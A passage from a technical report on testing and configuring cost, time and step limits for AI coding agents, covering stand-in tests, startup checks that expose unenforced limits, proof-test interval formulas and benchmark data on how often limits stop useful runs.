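| 20 | Finished | $0 | The model has no price, or the program ignores the usage figures |

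The OpenHands test described earlier started with spending already recorded. A test like that doesn't check whether spending is counted, so it would pass even if the model had no price set.

A test of the parser shows only that the program read the number 1, which it could do without ever using it. A test with all the limits at their normal values doesn't show that a particular limit works, because any of them can end the run. Suppose the run above also had a limit of five steps. It would end after four calls if the cost limit worked and after five if it didn't, so a test that checked only whether the run stopped would pass either way.

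A test therefore has to check the stated reason for a stop. When a budget stops a run, Docker Agent records which limit was reached, the amount used and the maximum. A test has to look for this record because Docker's evaluation tool doesn't count a budget stop as a failure or an error.

Testing against a real provider can also be cheap. The blogger LinuxJedi set a limit of one cent and asked Claude Code for a 2,000-word essay. The run cost 8.4 cents and stopped after 48 output tokens, with the result `error_max_budget_usd` and exit code 1. The main usage fields showed zero tokens, so a test that calculated spending from them would have got zero. The figures for the individual model showed almost 32,000 tokens.

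### Repeating the test where limits often fail

A test of sub-agents can have the stand-in's first answer start five that each make two calls and finish. If each sub-agent has its own $1 limit, all ten calls go through, because none spends more than 60 cents, and they add $3 to the parent's spending. With a shared limit, the total should stay below $2.50, which allows for overshoot from five simultaneous calls.

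To check a resumed session, the test kills the program after the third answer, when it has spent 90 cents, and then resumes the session. One more call should bring the total to $1.20 and end the run. If the restart has reset the counter, the program will make four more calls and spend $2.10 in total.

The operator can test how the program handles an unknown price by giving it an invented model name. The program should either not start or calculate the cost using a deliberately high price.

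The test also needs repeating for every login method the runs use, because a program may price calls or handle refusals differently with a subscription than with an API key. LinuxJedi reports that Claude Code's limit works with both, although the post shows only one run. Similarly, testing a LiteLLM personal budget with the developer's own key wouldn't show that the budget doesn't cover team keys.

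The other limits need different tests:

- For a time limit, the agent runs a command that sleeps for ten minutes, ignores the TERM signal and starts a child process. With a limit of five seconds, the test checks that both processes have ended shortly afterwards.
- For a limit on captured text, a command prints 100,000 lines, and the test measures how much of that text reaches the stand-in in the next request.
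- For a step limit, the stand-in reports no usage, so the cost limit can't act, and counts the calls.

A stand-in can't show whether the provider has changed its prices or the format of its usage figures, so an occasional live test is worth a few cents. *Cost Framework* recommends deliberately exceeding a LiteLLM limit, confirming that the gateway refuses the next request with status 429, recording the result, and repeating the test after every upgrade. For example, a test of personal budgets on team keys would have passed with LiteLLM 1.94.0 and failed with 1.94.1.

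LiteLLM returns 429 both when a run exceeds its budget and when a program sends requests too quickly, so the status code alone doesn't show that the budget limit works. A fast test could hit the rate limit and appear to confirm a budget that doesn't work.

### Design rules that expose a broken limit

Tests depend on someone remembering to run them. A program can also check its limits at startup and exit if one of them can't work. In the following pseudocode, the code that enforces each limit adds the limit's name to `active_limits`.

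```
function main(file, task):
    s = load(file)
    agent = prepare_agent(s)
    for name in limits_set_in(s):
        if name not in agent.active_limits:
            fail(name + " is set but nothing enforces it")
    print(agent.active_limits)
    agent.run(task)
```

With this check, the faulty program from the earlier section would stop before its first model call, because no code enforced `max_cost_usd`. Code that only validates the setting wouldn't register its name. The check can't detect code that registers a limit and then compares the wrong numbers, so the overrun test is still necessary.

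The same rule applies when a limit depends on something missing, such as a database or a model's price. If the operator has set a cost limit and the program can't measure cost, it should refuse to start. An operator experimenting with a private model can then remove the limit deliberately.

A program should also reject settings that no code reads. Docker, for example, treats a reference to a nonexistent budget as an error. A named budget that no agent refers to needs a separate check, because it limits nothing.

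If a price is missing during a run, the program can fail closed by stopping or by charging a high default price. Anthropic's gateway charges a default and gives a warning at startup and another when the model is first used. A default is safe only if it's at least as high as the real price. If the model cost twice the default, a developer could spend twice the cap.

Zero and negative values need a safe meaning too. Anthropic treats a cap of zero as a block on every request. Bernstein, a program that coordinates several coding agents, treats zero and negative limits as unlimited, according to its *Orchestrator hardening primitives*. An operator who typed 0 to stop all spending would remove the limit instead. An invalid value in Bernstein's environment variable produces only a warning in the log, which may go unread during an overnight run.

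Finally, the program should report at startup which limits are active, with their values and units. The report has to come from the code that enforces the limits. If it came from the settings file, the faulty program would list its $5 cost limit as active. Anthropic's gateway similarly lets an administrator request each developer's effective cap and spending so far. This is more useful than a list of the configured caps, because the gateway may have to choose between caps for the developer, their group and the whole organisation.

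### How often to test

Functional safety, the engineering of protective systems such as emergency shutdown valves, has a formula for choosing how often to test them. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, give the example of a tank with a separate system that prevents overfilling if the normal controls fail. If that system breaks, nobody notices until it is needed or tested. A cost limit can break unnoticed in the same way.

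Suppose a limit breaks at an average rate λ and the operator tests it at intervals of τ. The chance that it breaks during one interval is about λτ. On average, the break comes halfway through, so the limit is out of order for the remaining half of the interval. The fraction of time it is out of order is therefore about

λτ/2.

With λ = 0.2 a year, or one break every five years, this gives:

| Test interval | Share of time out of order |
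| --- | --- |
| One year | 10% |
| Three months | 2.5% |
| One month | 0.8% |
| One week | 0.2% |

The approximation works when λτ is small. The exact formula, 1 − (1 − e^(−λτ))/(λτ), gives 9.4% for yearly tests. The 1% failure probability used earlier for each of two limits would correspond to testing about every five weeks.

The rate of 0.2 is only an assumption, and the catalogue by Khan can't supply a measured value for λ.

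The formula assumes that the limit worked at the start, that it breaks at a constant rate, and that each test leaves it as good as new. Rausand and Lundteigen write in *Imperfect Proof-Testing* that a perfect test must reproduce the conditions of a real emergency, detect every hidden fault, introduce no new faults, and be followed by perfect repair. They call these requirements unrealistic but sometimes close enough.

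A test with a stand-in falls short because it can't detect faults that involve the real provider. Yokogawa's *Effects on PFDavg due to changes during the operational lifetime*, a white paper from a maker of industrial control systems, gives a formula for partial tests. If a test detects a share c of faults and the rest stay hidden for the system's lifetime T, the fraction of time out of order is about

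cλτ/2 + (1 − c)λT/2.

Suppose a weekly stand-in test detects 80% of faults and the operator keeps the system for three years. The first term, for faults the test detects, is 0.15%, and the second, for faults it misses, is 6%, so testing daily instead of weekly would hardly help. A yearly live test that detected the remaining faults would cut the total to about 2%.

Limits tend to break when someone changes the program, its configuration or the provider's service, rather than through wear as a valve does, so the failure rate λ isn't really constant. Testing after every upgrade, before any real run, catches many faults. Regular tests are still useful for changes the operator doesn't hear about, such as new prices. The first test matters most for a limit that has never worked, because the fault is already there to find.

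### Choosing values from measured runs

A limit can also stop a good run, which wastes the money already spent and the time of whoever has to restart it. Operators can reduce these stops by measuring normal runs before setting the limit.

Terminal-Bench is a set of command-line tasks for agents. To set the limits for version 4.0, its developers first ran the tasks with generous limits on time, memory and processor use, then chose values that didn't affect the results. The new version has fewer timeouts than the previous one. In an earlier experiment with Terminal-Bench 2.0, Anthropic found that infrastructure errors affected 5.8% of runs when the program running the tasks strictly enforced each task's resource allowance. Tripling the allowance cut this to 2.1%, and removing the cap cut it to 0.5%.

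Measurements can also show when a higher limit stops helping. In *EpiBench* (2026), which tests agents on research tasks, raising the limit from 5 tool calls to 10 improved success rates, but raising it to 15 made little difference. An operator can run the same comparison on coding tasks, which need more steps.

*Cost Framework* sets budgets at measured weekly spending plus 20%. That margin is reasonable for a weekly total, where cheap and expensive runs partly cancel out, but it's too tight for a single run because the cost of the same task varies so much.

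The right cost limit for a single run depends on how much is lost when the limit stops a good run and how much a runaway spends before the limit stops it. Suppose an operator makes 1,000 runs a month, and five are runaways that continue until they reach the cost limit. The operator knows from past runs how many good runs each possible limit would have stopped.

| Limit | Good runs stopped | Money lost on them | Money lost on runaways | Total |
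| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $10 | 20 | $200 | $50 | $250 |
| $20 | 2 | $40 | $100 | $140 |
| $50 | 0 | $0 | $250 | $250 |

The $20 limit is the cheapest of the three. The table counts a stopped run as worthless and leaves out the cost of restarting it. Counting staff time would favour a higher limit, and pausing runs instead of ending them would favour a lower one.

If runs keep reaching the limit, the operator should find out why before raising it, because a higher limit would only make the underlying problem more expensive. Gleap, which offers agents for handling support tickets, suggests looking for a tool that returns too much data, instructions that make the agent repeat steps, or a task that needs splitting.

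Gleap also tells an agent to finish up when it has spent three quarters of its cost limit. The company says this usually works but gives no figures, and Ramp found that agents ignored a running count of their budget. A direct instruction may work better than a count, but the limit still has to stop the run if the agent keeps going.

AWS's *Agent cost governance and continuous optimization* recommends slowing agents down gradually instead of shutting them off. Slowing them causes fewer false stops but, like a rate cap, never ends a runaway run, so it needs a hard limit as well.

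### Making the intended limit act first

When several limits apply, the one that stops work most cleanly should normally act first. With a cost limit in the agent program, the program can save the work and report why it stopped, whereas a gateway can only refuse requests, which the agent may then retry. The gateway's limit should therefore be at least the agent program's limit plus its possible overshoot. For the earlier run with a $10 limit and 20 agents making 60-cent calls, that is $10 plus $12, or $22.

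Operators should check the order in which limits take effect against real runs, because it can change with the size of the context. *Async-RBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that delegate work, allows the main agent 100 responses and each sub-agent 40, with a shared emergency cutoff at 5 million tokens. In this report's running example, one agent would send its 5-millionth input token on turn 62, so a cutoff that counted cached input in full would stop the run well before the main agent's 100-response limit.

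Thresholds also need to be far enough apart that a single call can't skip one. Bernstein warns at 80% of its cost limit, starts shutting down less important work at 95% and stops at 100%. With a $10 limit and 60-cent calls, a run could go from $9.45 to $10.05 in one call and miss the 95% stage.

An agent stuck in a cheap loop might take hours to reach the cost limit, so a step limit can stop it first. Gleap keeps an automatic step limit for this purpose and marks the two kinds of stop differently. When a backstop ends a run that another limit should have stopped first, the operator should test that other limit before the next run.

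### How often limits end useful runs

No 2026 measurement from production use appears to have been published. Benchmarks give some figures, but their tasks and limits differ from those in ordinary work.

In *Codoku*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave five models 300 puzzles each, in which an agent had to fill the gaps in a program. Each run was limited to one hour, $15 and 128 model requests. Of the 1,500 runs, 784 ended at a limit: 694 at the time limit, 56 at the request limit and 34 at the cost limit.

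Most of the stopped runs probably weren't close to success. When Li and colleagues doubled all three limits for GPT-5.6 Sol on 54 large puzzles, the model solved eight more and still ran out of time on 40. The paper doesn't make clear how those 54 relate to the 54 large puzzles the model had already solved.

The same limit can also be generous for one model and tight for another. The median time to solve a large puzzle was 10.1 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol and 52.8 minutes for Kimi K3, so the one-hour limit probably cut off some Kimi K3 runs that would have succeeded.

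In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), a limit of 5 million tokens stopped 21 of 60 runs. The researchers repeated those runs without enforcing the limit, and some produced substantially better results. The memory-research agent in *Just-In-Time Agent Memory with Runtime Agentic Research* (2026) rarely reached its limit of 20 rounds. On three of four benchmarks, it finished at least 82.8% of queries within five rounds. Between 0% and 4.7% of queries reached the limit, depending on the benchmark, and the agent then built its result from the evidence it had.

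Saving the work makes a false stop less harmful for coding agents too, because the code may already be correct. Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026), in *Termination Lag*, saved each agent's changes after every step and later ran the benchmark's tests on them. In successful runs by two open models, a median of 35% to 60% of the steps came after the first correct version, depending on the model and benchmark. The agents spent most of those steps running tests and reading files. They couldn't see the benchmark's tests, so some of this checking was necessary.

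Letting a run continue can also ruin a correct solution. Across the settings Cim and colleagues examined, 1% to 8% of the runs that reached a correct version later broke it and ended with a wrong one. An operator whose run stops at a limit should therefore test the saved changes before paying for another attempt. The proposed $10 limit on the OpenHands benchmark might also have lost fewer than the 20 solutions at risk, since some of those runs may already have had a correct patch when they reached $10.
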